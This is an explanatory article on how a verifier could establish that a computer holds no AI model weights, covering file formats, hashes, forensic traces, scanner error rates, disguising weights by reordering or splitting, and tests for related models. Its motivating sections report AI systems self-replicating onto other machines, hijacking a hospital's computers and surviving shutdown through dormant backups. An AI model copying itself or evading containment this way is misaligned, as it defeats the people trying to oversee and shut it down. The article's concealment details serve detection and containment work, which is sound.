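# Verifying that no AI model is present on a computer

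## What a model is on a computer, and what its absence would mean

A trained AI model on a computer is a file of numbers. Anyone who has the file can copy it to another disk, encrypt it, rewrite it in a different format or leave it untouched for years. Verifying that no AI model is present on a computer means establishing that the machine holds no such file in any form, and convincing someone who will not take the owner's word for it. The methods come from virus scanning, digital forensics, cryptography and arms control.

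Verification involves two parties, whose names come from cryptography. The *prover* owns or runs the computer and claims that it holds no model. The *verifier* checks the claim and does not trust the prover. The prover might be a company and the verifier a court-appointed expert, or both might be governments. A less obvious case is a hospital whose computers an AI system has broken into. The hospital's staff are honest and want to know the truth, but if the AI still controls a machine, it also controls what appears on the screen, so the verifier has to treat the computer as if a dishonest prover ran it.

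### Weights and the program that runs them

Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called *weights* or parameters, a little at a time until a neural network produces useful output. The weights do nothing until a separate program reads them, converts the user's input into numbers, and puts those numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions with the weights. A model consists of the weights and a small program to run them, but developers who release a model mostly release the weights. Unsloth's *Qwen3.6 27B GGUF*, the download page for a version of a model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2026, describes the original release as weights and configuration files.

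The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes in *Qwen3.6-27B* how he ran that model on his own computer. He installed llama-server, a general-purpose program, with one command and started it with the model's name and some settings. On its first run, the program downloaded a file of about 17 GB and saved it in a cache folder. The model then generated about 25 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second.

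The program that runs a model can also run many others, so finding it on a disk proves little. The owner may have installed it and never downloaded any weights. Its absence proves even less, because anyone can reinstall it in a few minutes. The weights come from an expensive training run, nobody can retype them, and the program can't run a model without them, so searching for a model mainly means searching for weights.

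### How much room the weights take

The size of the weights follows from two numbers:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 16 bits per parameter, a common format for released models, the weights of a model with 27 billion parameters take up 27 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 billion bytes, or 54 GB. The division by 8 converts bits to bytes. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 13.5 GB. Developers shrink a model this way by rounding every weight to a coarser value that needs fewer bits, which is called quantization. In *Gemma 3 QAT Models*, Yvinec and Culliton (2025) compare it to compressing an image by using fewer colours. Rounding can make a model worse, and for Google's Gemma 3 models they reduced the damage by training for about 5,000 more steps with the rounding simulated.

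Real files tend to be somewhat larger than the formula predicts. Yvinec and Culliton give 14.1 GB for the 4-bit weights of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and the 4-bit file that Willison downloaded was 16.8 GB. One reason is that developers often keep the parts of a model that rounding harms most at full precision. According to FriendliAI, a company that runs models for customers, one 4-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B has 12.56 GB stored at 4 bits and almost 7 GB at 16 bits, most of the latter in the tables that convert between tokens and numbers. The parameter counts in model names are also approximate. Qwen3.6-27B takes up 55.6 GB in its original form, which at 16 bits per parameter works out to 27.8 billion parameters.

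A verifier can use the formula to work out the minimum storage a model needs. A chip with a few megabytes of memory cannot hold 13.5 GB, so there is no need to search it for a whole model. But 13.5 GB is less than 1.5% of an ordinary one-terabyte disk, and an owner could easily fail to notice it.

### Running and dormant models

A model is running when a program has loaded its weights into memory and is computing with them. Running it takes more memory than the weights alone, because the program must also keep a record of the conversation, which grows with the length of the text. In the table below, the weight sizes come from Yvinec and Culliton, and the memory needed for running comes from *GPU Memory Requirements*, a University of Virginia guide for users of its computing cluster.

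| Gemma 3 model | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Running at 4 bits, 4,000 tokens of text | Running at 4 bits, 128,000 tokens of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 8 GB | 2.6 GB | 2.8 GB | 14 GB |
| 12 billion parameters | 24 GB | 6.6 GB | 8 GB | 32.8 GB |
| 27 billion parameters | 54 GB | 14.1 GB | 17.6 GB | 61 GB |

A running model also draws power, keeps processors busy and, if people or other programs use it from elsewhere, sends and receives data. A *dormant* model, which is stored but not running, does none of this and needs no special chip or network connection. Until somebody loads it, it only takes up space on a disk, which may not even be connected to a computer.

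The distinction between storing a model and running it matters for a common reassurance about AI systems that escape control. CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* quotes several computer scientists who think a takeover is unlikely. One of them, John Thickstun of Cornell University, points out that an AI would need many advanced chips, which are scarce and subject to export restrictions. This is a good argument about running models at scale, but it doesn't apply to a dormant copy, which needs only storage, and that is cheap and widely available.

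Even for running models, the scarcity of computing power helps a verifier less than one might hope. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, 2026), so the places that could run one are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have trained it.

### Who would want such a check

The most dramatic users would be people responding to an AI system that has spread. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do on short notice about a dangerous AI already spread around the world. One option is to shut down the internet by withdrawing the routes that carry traffic between networks, disabling the system that translates domain names into addresses, or physically disconnecting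 the exchanges where networks meet. He doubts that any of these would work fully, and concludes that even a successful shutdown of routing would "contain, but not eradicate" the AI. People would then have to eradicate it by some other means, and organise that effort without the internet.

Vermeer runs into a similar difficulty when he considers destroying electronics with high-altitude nuclear detonations, because the AI might recover from backups, which are dormant models. He also discusses specialised AI tools that would spread from machine to machine and remove the rogue system wherever they found it. These tools would need some way to recognise the system, and Vermeer regards them as speculative and their effect on a sophisticated opponent as uncertain.

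The scenario is extreme, and Vermeer calls his analysis preliminary, but the scenario's technical premise is more plausible. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at Palisade Research in which models copied weights to other machines and set up working replicas there. Outside a test, a shutdown by the developer might then fail, according to Colgan and colleagues, because copies would already be running on other people's infrastructure. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) urges developers to prepare rapid, flexible containment measures. Whoever contains an incident must at some point decide which machines may go back online, and a single dormant copy on one of them could be enough to restart the incident.

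If two governments agreed not to keep models of a certain kind, each would want to check that the other had complied, while revealing as little as possible about what else was on its own computers. Courts are the third group that would want a check, when they order a company to delete a model.

### Three meanings of "no AI here"

These users would not all want the same claim verified. The narrowest claim is that a computer holds no copy of one named model, which is usually what incident responders and courts would want to establish. An advantage of this claim is that the verifier may have the original model to compare against. The standard tool for comparison is a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. A widely used method, SHA-256, produces 256 bits whether the file is a one-page letter or 54 GB of weights. Identical files always have identical hashes, and changing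 a single bit of a file gives a completely different hash. If a file on the prover's disk has the same hash as the named model, the verifier can conclude that the computer holds a copy.

A different hash does not prove that a file holds a different model. The 55.6 GB original of Qwen3.6-27B and the 16.8 GB version that Willison ran have different hashes, yet most people would call both of them Qwen3.6-27B. So before anyone can check that a computer holds "no copy" of a model, they need a definition of "copy" that says whether it includes a rounded version or one that somebody has trained further on new material. A computer scientist can measure how similar two sets of weights are, but the treaty or court order has to specify how similar they must be to count as copies.

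A broader claim is that the computer holds no model above some level of capability. An arms control agreement would probably need this, because a party could easily get round a ban on one named model by using another. The verifier then has no original to compare with, and may be looking for a model that nobody outside the prover's organisation has seen. File size is easy to measure but is a poor substitute for capability. Qwen, the developer of Qwen3.6-27B, says that the model beats its predecessor on all the major coding benchmarks, although the predecessor takes up 807 GB, more than fourteen times as much. This is the developer's own claim and concerns only coding, but it suggests that a limit in gigabytes that seemed sensible for one generation of models could let through an equally capable model from the next. The verifier could measure capability directly by running a model on test questions,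 but only if it already had the model.

The broadest claim is that the computer holds no machine-learned model at all, which is usually false on an ordinary computer. Apple's report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a language model of about 3 billion parameters, built to run on Apple's own chips, at the core of the AI features in its software. Microsoft's *Windows Copilot+ AI components* lists image-generating models among the parts of Windows on the company's Copilot+ PCs, and Pureinfotech's *What is Windows Copilot Runtime?* reports that the system includes more than 40 AI models. Flagship phones can also now run models of up to about 4 billion parameters at 4 bits, or about 2 GB by the size formula, according to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

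Google Chrome is a difficult case because it downloads and deletes its model automatically. 9to5Google's *Google Chrome takes up 4GB of storage on your computer for AI* (2026) reported that Chrome had been placing a 4 GB file of weights on people's computers without telling them directly. Google replied that it had offered the model, Gemini Nano, since 2024. heise online's *Commotion about unsolicited AI file downloads in Chrome* reported that the German outlet found no such file on its own test systems. Both reports can be right. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that the browser usually downloads the model when a website or extension first uses a built-in AI function. Chrome picks a version to suit the hardware and deletes the model if disk space runs low. Updates are automatic, and each one is a complete new set of weights.

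An honest prover could therefore declare that a laptop holds no language model and be wrong a day later, after only browsing the web. A verifier could allow for such cases with a list of permitted models and their hashes, but every update from Google would make part of the list out of date.

Machine-learned models also have no minimum size. A simple spam filter may consist of a few thousand learned numbers, and a formula that predicts house prices from twenty learned coefficients needs only 80 bytes at 32 bits each. Models this small can be anywhere on a computer and give no reason for concern, so a useful claim that no model is present has to specify which model, or what level of capability, it rules out.

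### One find against every place

Suppose the parties have agreed on what to look for. Presence is then easy to prove, at least in principle: the verifier finds one file, loads it, and it works. It makes no difference how much of the disk remains unsearched. To prove absence the verifier must rule out every place where the weights could be, including deleted files whose contents are still on the disk, the memory of the graphics card, and any drive that someone unplugged before the inspection. (A verifier who is allowed to destroy data has another course, which is to overwrite a place instead of examining it.)

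Ruling out a place means deciding that the bytes in it are not weights. Some bytes are easy to dismiss, such as a text document that opens and reads as a text document. For others the verifier may have little more to go on than statistics. The commonest one is *entropy*, which measures how unpredictable data are. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p₂₅₆ are the shares of each of the 256 possible byte values in a file, then

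entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p₂₅₆ log₂ p₂₅₆)

in bits per byte, where a value that never occurs contributes nothing. A file that repeats one byte throughout has an entropy of 0. If two values occur equally often the entropy is 1, and if all 256 do it is 8, the maximum. English text comes to between 4 and 5. Encrypted data come very close to 8, whether the data underneath are a model or somebody's holiday photographs, so a high reading can tell a verifier where the difficulty lies without resolving it.

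A search can clear a computer that holds a model, which is a *missed detection*, or flag one that does not, which is a *false alarm*. In a hypothetical incident, 100 of 10,000 computers hold a copy, and the search misses 1% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It should find about 99 of the copies but also flag about 99 of the 9,900 clean computers, so about half of its alarms would be false.

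A clean result lowers the chance that a given computer holds a copy from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. This is less reassuring for the responders, who need all hundred copies gone. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance of catching every copy is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so at least one copy is likely to survive.

Even that figure depends on an error rate measured on known examples, very likely models that nobody had tried to hide. The misses may well not be independent, either. If one AI system made all the copies, it may have hidden them all the same way, in which case a search that misses one will probably miss most of the rest.

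## How a scan finds a model that nobody has hidden

Most models on ordinary computers are easy to find because somebody downloaded a file, a program put it in a default folder, and nobody has moved or changed it since. A scan can start with quick checks and move on to slower ones. It can list the files, read the first bytes of each, compare hashes, look for large arrays of numbers, and look for the programs that run models.

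Before scanning, the verifier should copy the whole disk bit by bit, including areas that no current file occupies, and hash the copy so that both parties can later check that nobody has altered it. Working from a copy also protects the evidence, since even starting a computer writes to its disk. At 500 MB a second, copying a one-terabyte disk takes about 33 minutes.

### Names, sizes and first bytes

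The list of files gives each file's name, size, folder and date. A verifier looking for a model with 27 billion parameters can start with the files above 10 GB, since most personal computers have few of them. File names may also help. ggml's *gguf.md*, the specification of the GGUF format that llama.cpp uses, recommends names like Hermes-2-Pro-Llama-3-8B-F16.gguf, which gives the model, its 8 billion parameters and its 16-bit weights. But a large model may be split into numbered files that each fall below the size limit, and anyone can rename a file. Ollama, another program for running models, names every weight file after its hash.

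The first bytes of a file are a better guide than its name, because most programs need them to open the file at all.

| Format | How a file begins | What else a scanner can read |
|---|---|---|
| GGUF | The letters GGUF, then a version number | The type of model, often its name and author, and the shape of every array of weights |
| safetensors | The length of the header, then "{" | The name, number format and shape of every array |
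| PyTorch | Like any other ZIP archive | A file called data.pkl inside the archive |
| ONNX | No fixed identifying bytes | A description of the network, with the weights of large models in a separate file |

GGUF is the easiest of these to recognise. The four letters are the bytes 47 47 55 46 in hexadecimal, which random data would match about once in 4.3 billion tries. That is rare enough when the scanner checks only the start of each file, but the verifier will also want to search every position on the disk to catch deleted files that no longer appear in the file list. One terabyte of random-looking data should contain about 10¹² ÷ 2³² ≈ 233 accidental matches. Requiring the next four bytes to hold a version number of 1, 2 or 3 removes practically all of them. The scanner should also look for GGUF's relatives. The manual of a library that reads these files, docs.rs' *gguf rs*, gives identifying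 bytes for four more formats, GGML, GGMF, GGJT and GGLA.

The GGUF specification requires a file to give the model's architecture, for example "llama". It only recommends including the model's name, its author and the person who quantized it, so a valid file can lack the information that identifies which model it contains.

Hugging Face, a company that runs the largest site for sharing models, created safetensors so that opening a model could not run somebody else's code. The format has no fixed marker, but according to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the first eight bytes give the length of a header, and the header must start with a curly bracket. A recognition routine by the programmer Amirhossein Naghsh Nilchi therefore checks that a header of that length would fit inside the file and that it starts and ends with curly brackets. About one in 470 billion 10 GB files of random bytes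 would pass the length check and have the opening bracket in the right place.

A scanner that has recognised the format can read the header without loading any weights. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* does this for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and gets a list of entries such as "h.10.ln_1.weight", each with the array's number format and dimensions. The scanner can multiply the dimensions of each array and add up the results to get the number of parameters, which is often enough to narrow the model down to a few candidates.

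PyTorch, which many developers use to train models, saves a model as a ZIP archive containing a file called data.pkl (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, *SafePickle*, 2026). Word documents and phone apps are ZIP archives too, so the scanner has to look inside each one. It should also unpack other kinds of archive, since an honest owner may have compressed a model to save space. *SafePickle* tested existing scanners on pickle files (the "pkl" in data.pkl) wrapped in formats such as tar and gzip, and the scanners consistently failed.

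A scan can also have difficulty with ONNX, a format for moving models between programs. mmapped.blog's *Transposing tensor files* explains that an ONNX file cannot exceed two gigabytes, so a larger model keeps its weights in a second file that the first one refers to. The second file may have no header, so if somebody deletes the small first file, only an unlabelled block of numbers remains.

### Comparing hashes with a list of known models

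A file's header can name the model it contains, but anyone can edit the header. A matching hash is much stronger evidence. The verifier computes the SHA-256 hash of each candidate file and looks it up in a list of hashes of known models. Ollama keeps a list of hashes for every model it downloads. The verifier can start with that list but should recompute the hashes from the files, because the hash in a file's name may not match its contents.

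Somebody has to keep the list up to date. Sharma, an engineer at the software company Red Hat, says in the 2026 talk *The AI Odyssey* that Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models. Ohayon and colleagues report that over two quarters users uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle-based files and about 900,000 safetensors files, or roughly 12,000 files a day in total. The list's length is not a major obstacle, since even ten million hashes take up only 320 MB. Private models are a bigger problem, because only the developer can supply the hash of a model that never left the developer's machines, and a government that is cheating on a treaty is unlikely to volunteer it.

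The match also has to be exact, and people change model files for ordinary reasons. A GGUF file holds the model's description together with its weights, so correcting a spelling mistake in the description changes the file's hash even though the weights stay the same. A program may pad the header of a safetensors file with spaces, so two programs can save identical weights as different bytes. *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), by the security company Trail of Bits, found that a safetensors file at that time remained valid if someone appended arbitrary data to it. The added data would also change the hash.

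A verifier can partly solve this problem by hashing each array of weights separately and ignoring the header. This catches a copy that somebody has re-saved with a new description. It fails if somebody has rounded the weights or *fine-tuned* the model (trained it further on new material), even if each weight changed only slightly. To trace an altered model, the verifier has to compare the weights themselves.

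A hash can still find a fine-tuned model in one common case. With a method called LoRA, which takes relatively little computing power, developers leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional numbers, called an adapter. Ohayon and colleagues mention that users have made more than 36,000 adapters for a single image-generating model, FLUX.1-dev. The original model is still on the disk with its original hash if the owner keeps the adapter in a separate file, but not if the owner has merged the two.

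### Large arrays of numbers

Some weights have no header to read, such as those in the second file of a large ONNX model or in the remains of a deleted GGUF file after new data has overwritten its beginning. The verifier can still look at how often each byte value occurs in them.

Developers often release models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. One byte of each number holds the sign and most of the exponent, which gives the number's rough size, and the other holds mostly the finer digits. Trained weights tend to be close to zero. Every positive weight between about 0.008 and 0.031 has the same sign-and-exponent byte, 3C in hexadecimal, and the corresponding negative weights all have BC. So every other byte in the file takes one of a few values most of the time, while the bytes in between look almost random. A scanner can detect this pattern by computing the entropy of the odd and even bytes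 separately.

Sensor readings, sound recordings and weather simulations are also long arrays of numbers, so this check is likely to raise far more false alarms than a header or hash check. It also works less well on quantized models. At 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values, and a good rounding scheme uses them fairly evenly, which removes much of the pattern.

### What the programs leave behind

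The last step is to look for programs that run models. Their settings, logs and folders often show a model's name and location. In a forensic study published in March 2026, researchers worked out what a verifier could expect from three popular programs, Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp.

They set up virtual machines (simulated computers) with Windows 11 and with Ubuntu 24.04, a version of Linux, and copied each machine's disk. Then they installed a program, downloaded particular models and copied the disk again, so that comparing the two copies would show what the program had added. They gave all six combinations of program and operating system the same script of ten prompts, which ranged from "How to make cake?" to requests for code. Some prompts contained unusual keywords that would be easy to search for afterwards. They captured the machine's memory during the chats, and also recorded network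 traffic and the files that each program read or wrote.

| Program | Traces of the model | Traces of its use |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama | A list of hashes for each model; weight files named after their hashes | Prompts typed at the command line; a server log |
| LM Studio | Weights in folders named after the publisher and the model | Complete, dated conversations; monthly server logs; documents that the user attached |
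| llama.cpp | A GGUF file wherever the user put it | The command that started the program, in the command-line history; otherwise only memory |

The researchers shut each machine down normally and searched its disk. They recovered all ten prompts and all ten answers from LM Studio on both Windows and Linux. From Ollama, they recovered all ten prompts on both systems but no answers. Ollama's history file also leaves out prompts sent by other programs. With llama.cpp, prompts typed as part of the starting command were saved in the command-line history on both systems, but prompts typed into a running chat left nothing on the disk. Only a memory capture taken before the shutdown erased them could have recovered those chat prompts.

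Some traces exist on only one operating system. Windows keeps records of which programs have run, called Prefetch files, and these can show that somebody used Ollama or LM Studio even if the program's own logs are gone. On Linux, a system file may contain Ollama's settings, including any non-default folder where it stores models.

Deleting a model can leave traces on the computer. Ollama's own removal command deletes the list of hashes and any weights that no other model on the machine shares. LM Studio, by contrast, leaves folders behind when a user removes a model, and small description files may remain after the weights are gone. Files that a user attached to a chat may also remain after the chat is deleted, and the conversation itself is often recoverable from the unused part of the disk. These traces suggest that a model was once there, which may be useful to a court. An incident responder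 will want to know whether anyone copied the weights elsewhere before they were deleted.

The study's main limitation for a verifier is that it doesn't measure how often a scan finds weights or wrongly flags a clean computer. The researchers wanted to reconstruct what a user had done with a model, so their 100% figures count prompts. They also tested only new installations, which lack the clutter that years of use leave on a real disk. They only partly examined Ollama running in containers, the sealed-off packages of software that are common on servers, and they left the traces of fine-tuning for later work. They recommend searching the whole disk for the GGUF marker, because a user can change the folder where Ollama or LM Studio stores models.

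LM Studio also comes with a small model for searching documents, so a computer with the program installed contains a model even if nobody has downloaded one.

A phone's memory can show which of several model files somebody used. In *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*, Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues describe ORISA, a tool for Android apps that run models on the phone itself. It first collects every file in the app's storage that has the identifying bytes of a model file. Then it compares each file's architecture, number of layers and other details with those in the app's memory until it finds a file that matches on all of them. In tests on ten apps, ORISA also recovered all of the conversation within the model's active context, which stays in memory after a user deletes the chat. It only works if the app is still running when the investigator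 gets the phone. A verifier could also use the comparison to detect that a file is missing, if the model described in memory matches no file in storage.

Some commercial forensic software has begun to offer such searches. Binalyze's *AI Models* describes a Linux collector that lists Ollama and Hugging Face models with their versions, sizes and hashes. The collector records only metadata for large weight files, so some of the hashes it lists are ones that Ollama or Hugging Face declared. That is reasonable for a company listing the models on its own computers, but a verifier who distrusts the owner would want to compute every hash from the weights.

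### Scanners that look for malware inside models

Most products sold as "model scanners" check whether a model file the user already has is safe to open, rather than searching a computer for models. The danger comes mainly from *pickle*, a format that PyTorch and other programs use to save objects in the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and an attacker can add an instruction that runs any command on the computer. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) presents one tool for catching such files and mentions others, including Picklescan and ModelScan. McRee's *ModelScan* (2025) recommends the tool of that name against malicious code in model files.

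An ordinary language model contains no malware, so a perfect malware scanner would report no problems on a computer with a hundred of them. That report is therefore not evidence that the computer holds no model.

Malware scanners are still instructive because researchers have measured how often they err. *Detecting AI Pickling* (Nice, 2026), a study for the security training organization SANS Institute, examined whether a company could rely on them to decide which outside models to let in. Nice tested four tools (Fickling, ModelScan, PickleScan and Python's own pickletools) on clean and deliberately poisoned files in three common formats. Scanning could detect the injected code without opening the model, but some tools flagged too many harmless models and others missed poisoned files in particular formats. Nice concludes that a pass-or-fail rule based on a single tool is brittle.

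Ohayon and colleagues give figures for three of these tools, the antivirus program ClamAV, and VirusTotal, a service that pools the results of dozens of antivirus engines. They used their own collection of 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face, and an older collection, PickleBall, of 255 harmless and 82 malicious files.

| Tool | Malicious files found, own collection | Harmless files flagged, own collection | Malicious files found, PickleBall | Harmless files flagged, PickleBall |
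|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 97.5% | 100% | 97.2% | 7.5% |
| ModelScan | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fickling | 57.1% | 14.3% | 88.2% | 42.9% |
| ClamAV | 3.8% | 0.2% | 26.8% | 0.9% |
| VirusTotal | 7.7% | 0.2% | 7.7% | 7.2% |

ModelScan found every malicious file because it flagged every file, so its perfect score is worthless here. PickleScan's false-alarm rate fell from 100% to 7.5% when the collection changed. The rate rose for the scanner that Ohayon and colleagues built, which learns from examples. Its best version flagged about 3% of the harmless files in their own collection, but 39% of those in PickleBall when it was trained only on their own. An inspector who reads a scanner's error rate should therefore ask which files the developers tested it on, and whether the disks to be inspected hold similar files.

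The VirusTotal figures have some bearing on hash lists because Ohayon and colleagues only looked up the files' hashes and did not upload the files. The service had records of fewer than one malicious file in twelve. A hash list would presumably do much better on popular models, since their files are public. For models that few people have seen, the detection rate may be closer to VirusTotal's.

### A search of a million machines

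False alarms become a bigger problem as the target becomes rarer. Suppose responders scan one million computers, ten of which hold the model, and the scan wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, a lower rate than any of the five malware tools achieved. The scan will flag about 1,000 clean computers and at most ten that hold the model.

share of alarms that are true = true finds ÷ (true finds + false alarms) = 10 ÷ (10 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

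When one computer in a hundred holds a copy, half the alarms can be true even at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Here the rate would have to be about 0.001% for half the alarms to be true. Hugging Face has a similar problem with malware scans. About 98% of the files flagged there as unsafe are harmless, according to Ohayon and colleagues. Malicious files are rare on the site, and the scanners also flag some functions that honest developers routinely use.

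A false alarm is fairly easy to resolve, since somebody can open the file and see whether it runs. If each flagged computer took an hour to check, 1,000 false alarms would take one person 25 working weeks. A second automatic test would leave only about one of them to check by hand, if it also had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and its errors were independent of the first test's.

In practice the errors will rarely be independent, because an archive of weather data that passes one test for weights will probably pass the next. The second test can also discard a real copy that passed the first. If two independent tests each catch 90% of copies, a scan that requires a file to pass both will catch 81%, or about eight of the ten.

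## Obfuscation: models that have been altered, split or disguised

A hash list misses any altered copy of a model, and a model can be altered in an enormous number of ways, some of which don't change its answers.

### Reordering neurons

A neural network consists of layers of *neurons*. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and, in the simplest design, replaces a negative sum with zero before passing it on. Take a network with one input and two neurons, which multiply the input by 2 and by 5. The output is 3 times the first neuron's result plus 4 times the second's. If the input is 1,

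output = 3 × 2 + 4 × 5 = 26

A file might store these weights as 2, 5, 3, 4. If somebody swaps the two neurons, the file contains 5, 2, 4, 3 and the output is 4 × 5 + 3 × 2, which is still 26. The swap doesn't change the output for any other input either, because the network can add the two results in either order. But the bytes have changed, so the file has a new hash.

The weights can also change in size without changing the output. If the first neuron's incoming weight doubles to 4 and its outgoing weight halves to 1.5, the output is still 1.5 × 4 + 4 × 5 = 26. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) notes that this kind of rescaling does not work on GPT-2, whose neurons use a smoother function instead of replacing negative sums with zero. Reordering the neurons does work on GPT-2.

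The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 model has 11,008 such neurons in each of its 32 layers. The number of ways to order the neurons in one layer has more than 39,000 digits, so no hash list could include every ordering.

Reordering alone hides less than one might expect from this number. The file still contains the same weights, so it keeps its size, its header and the pattern of byte values that identifies a large array of numbers. A verifier could also sort the numbers in each array before hashing them, so that a reordered copy would match the original. Sorting does not help if someone has rescaled, rounded or retrained the weights.

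### Other ways a model changes form

Developers usually alter models for reasons other than hiding them. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) counted 447,457 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, 99.64% of the language models examined. Developers also round weights, or *prune* a model by deleting weights or whole neurons that contribute little. Some change the number of layers. *Solar-10.7B*, which *FNF* (2026) uses as a test case for tracing models, reuses the weights of Mistral-7B but has 48 layers instead of 32.

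In *distillation*, a developer trains a new model to imitate the outputs of an old one. If the new model starts from random weights, it may behave much like the old one without containing any of its weights.

An owner can also divide a model among several files, or among several machines that each hold a few layers. If eight machines share a 13.5 GB model, each holds about 1.7 GB and none can run the model alone. Whether one of these machines "holds a model" depends on the definition the parties agreed on. Under any definition, a clean result for one machine means little if the verifier cannot inspect the other seven.

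### Tests for related weights

An altered model usually keeps some resemblance to the original. Fine-tuning, for example, changes most weights only slightly. Wang and colleagues compared 311 models bit by bit and counted the differences, and the models clustered by family. The method takes little computation, but it works only if the models have the same architecture and their weights are in the original order, so reordering the neurons defeats it.

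Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University made the comparison more statistically rigorous in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. Their test finds the neuron in one model that most resembles each neuron in the other. If one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, neuron 1 tends to match neuron 1, neuron 2 to match neuron 2, and so on. If the models were trained independently, the matching neurons are in random positions. The test uses these matches to calculate a *p-value*, the probability that independently trained models would agree at least this well by chance.

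The test identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture. It still worked on a model whose developers had continued training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, over a third as many as in the original training. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2.

But this *position test* relies on the neurons staying in place, so it fails if somebody reorders them after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues developed an *alignment test*, which matches up corresponding neurons before comparing them. It works despite reordering and changes of architecture. It can also trace single layers, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B were used in the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. Unlike the position test, it doesn't give exact p-values. Its results behaved much like p-values on 141 independent pairs,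 and they were almost zero for related pairs, even when the researchers had retrained entire layers from scratch.

Thakur and Khoury avoid the alignment step by computing something that reordering cannot change. In the two-neuron network, one can multiply each neuron's incoming weight by its outgoing weight and add the results:

2 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 26

Swapping the neurons leaves this sum unchanged, and so does doubling one weight and halving the other. In a real model, the same calculation is a product of two tables of weights,

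M = W_out × W_in

where W_in holds the weights going into a group of neurons and W_out the weights coming out. Independently trained models turn out to share part of the pattern in M. Thakur and Khoury subtract this part and compare what is left, which gives a score of 1 for identical models and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

In their tests on small language models, the score averaged 0.999 after rounding the weights to 8 or 6 bits, 0.980 after fine-tuning, and 0.937 after pruning 30 to 70% of the weights. Independently trained models averaged 0.003. Shuffling the neurons of fine-tuned models from four well-known families removed about 95% of the signal from a direct comparison of weights but did not change their score.

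The *product test* has limits. Distilled models scored 0.002, no more than unrelated ones, because they inherit no weights. CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 extensively on program code, scored only 0.336 against Llama 2, although none of the seven unrelated models in the comparison exceeded 0.0004. The test also requires both models to have the same number of layers and the same width, so it could not compare Solar with Mistral-7B.

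Another approach is to run the suspect model. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, feed 200 texts to a model and record how strongly each layer changes the model's internal state. Reordering does not affect these measurements, and models with different numbers of layers can still be compared. They compared 14 original models with 56 models from seven families. Their method found all 98 related pairs and matched none of the 672 unrelated ones.

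In Tang and colleagues' experiment, two earlier methods that compare weights directly missed 8.3% and 6.1% of the related pairs but raised no false alarms. Three that compare internal states found every related pair but also matched between 71% and 100% of the unrelated ones. Part of the problem is that models trained on similar data come to represent text in similar ways. The similarity measure can also give unrelated data a high score, and it gave two unrelated sets of random numbers 0.976 out of 1. Tang and colleagues used the same cut-off of 0.5 for every method, so some of the earlier methods might have done better with a different one.

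A test that made no errors on 672 pairs could still have a false-alarm rate as high as about 0.4%, if the pairs were independent. At that rate, checking a million computers with one suspect file each would produce about 4,000 false alarms.

### ZEN and the figure of 83%

In *Achieving Zen* (2026), Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology present ZEN, a tool that recovers a model's layers and weights from a snapshot of a running AI system's memory. It then recovers the program code that implements those layers. ZEN compares the model's design and code with a library of known models and picks the closest. It can also rebuild the model so that an investigator can test it.

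Encrypting the weights on disk does not stop ZEN, because the program running the model has to decrypt them in memory to use them. But the investigator needs a memory snapshot that nobody has tampered with, and the computer must not encrypt its memory in hardware. The model must also run on a common framework such as PyTorch, with an operating system and graphics processor that ZEN supports.

The researchers tested ZEN on seven well-known base models and 14 customised versions of them. Most of the 21 models process images, but the set also included versions of Llama and a small GPT-style model. ZEN named the right base model in all 21 cases. However, the library contained just those seven base models, so the right answer was always available, and the result gives little idea of how often ZEN would wrongly match a model from outside the library.

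Georgia Tech's announcement, *Is This Your AI?*, reports that ZEN succeeded even with models "differing by more than 83% from their original versions". In the paper, this figure is for one model, the image classifier MobileNetV3, and measures changes to program code. Fifteen of the 18 functions that implement the model (83.3%) were new or changed compared with MobileNetV2. The figure does not show that ZEN can recognise a model after somebody has changed 83% of its weights.

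ZEN identifies the base model without using the values of the weights. It traced Llama 3 to Llama 2 because the two have almost the same design and share code, although Meta trained Llama 3 separately. Such a match is useful evidence in a dispute over a software licence, but it would not be enough for a court that had ordered a company to delete a particular set of weights, because an independently trained model of the same design could produce the same match.

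### What a disk scan lacks

ZEN needs a running model, so it cannot find a dormant one. The tests for related weights work on stored models, but they need weights the verifier can read and something to compare them with.

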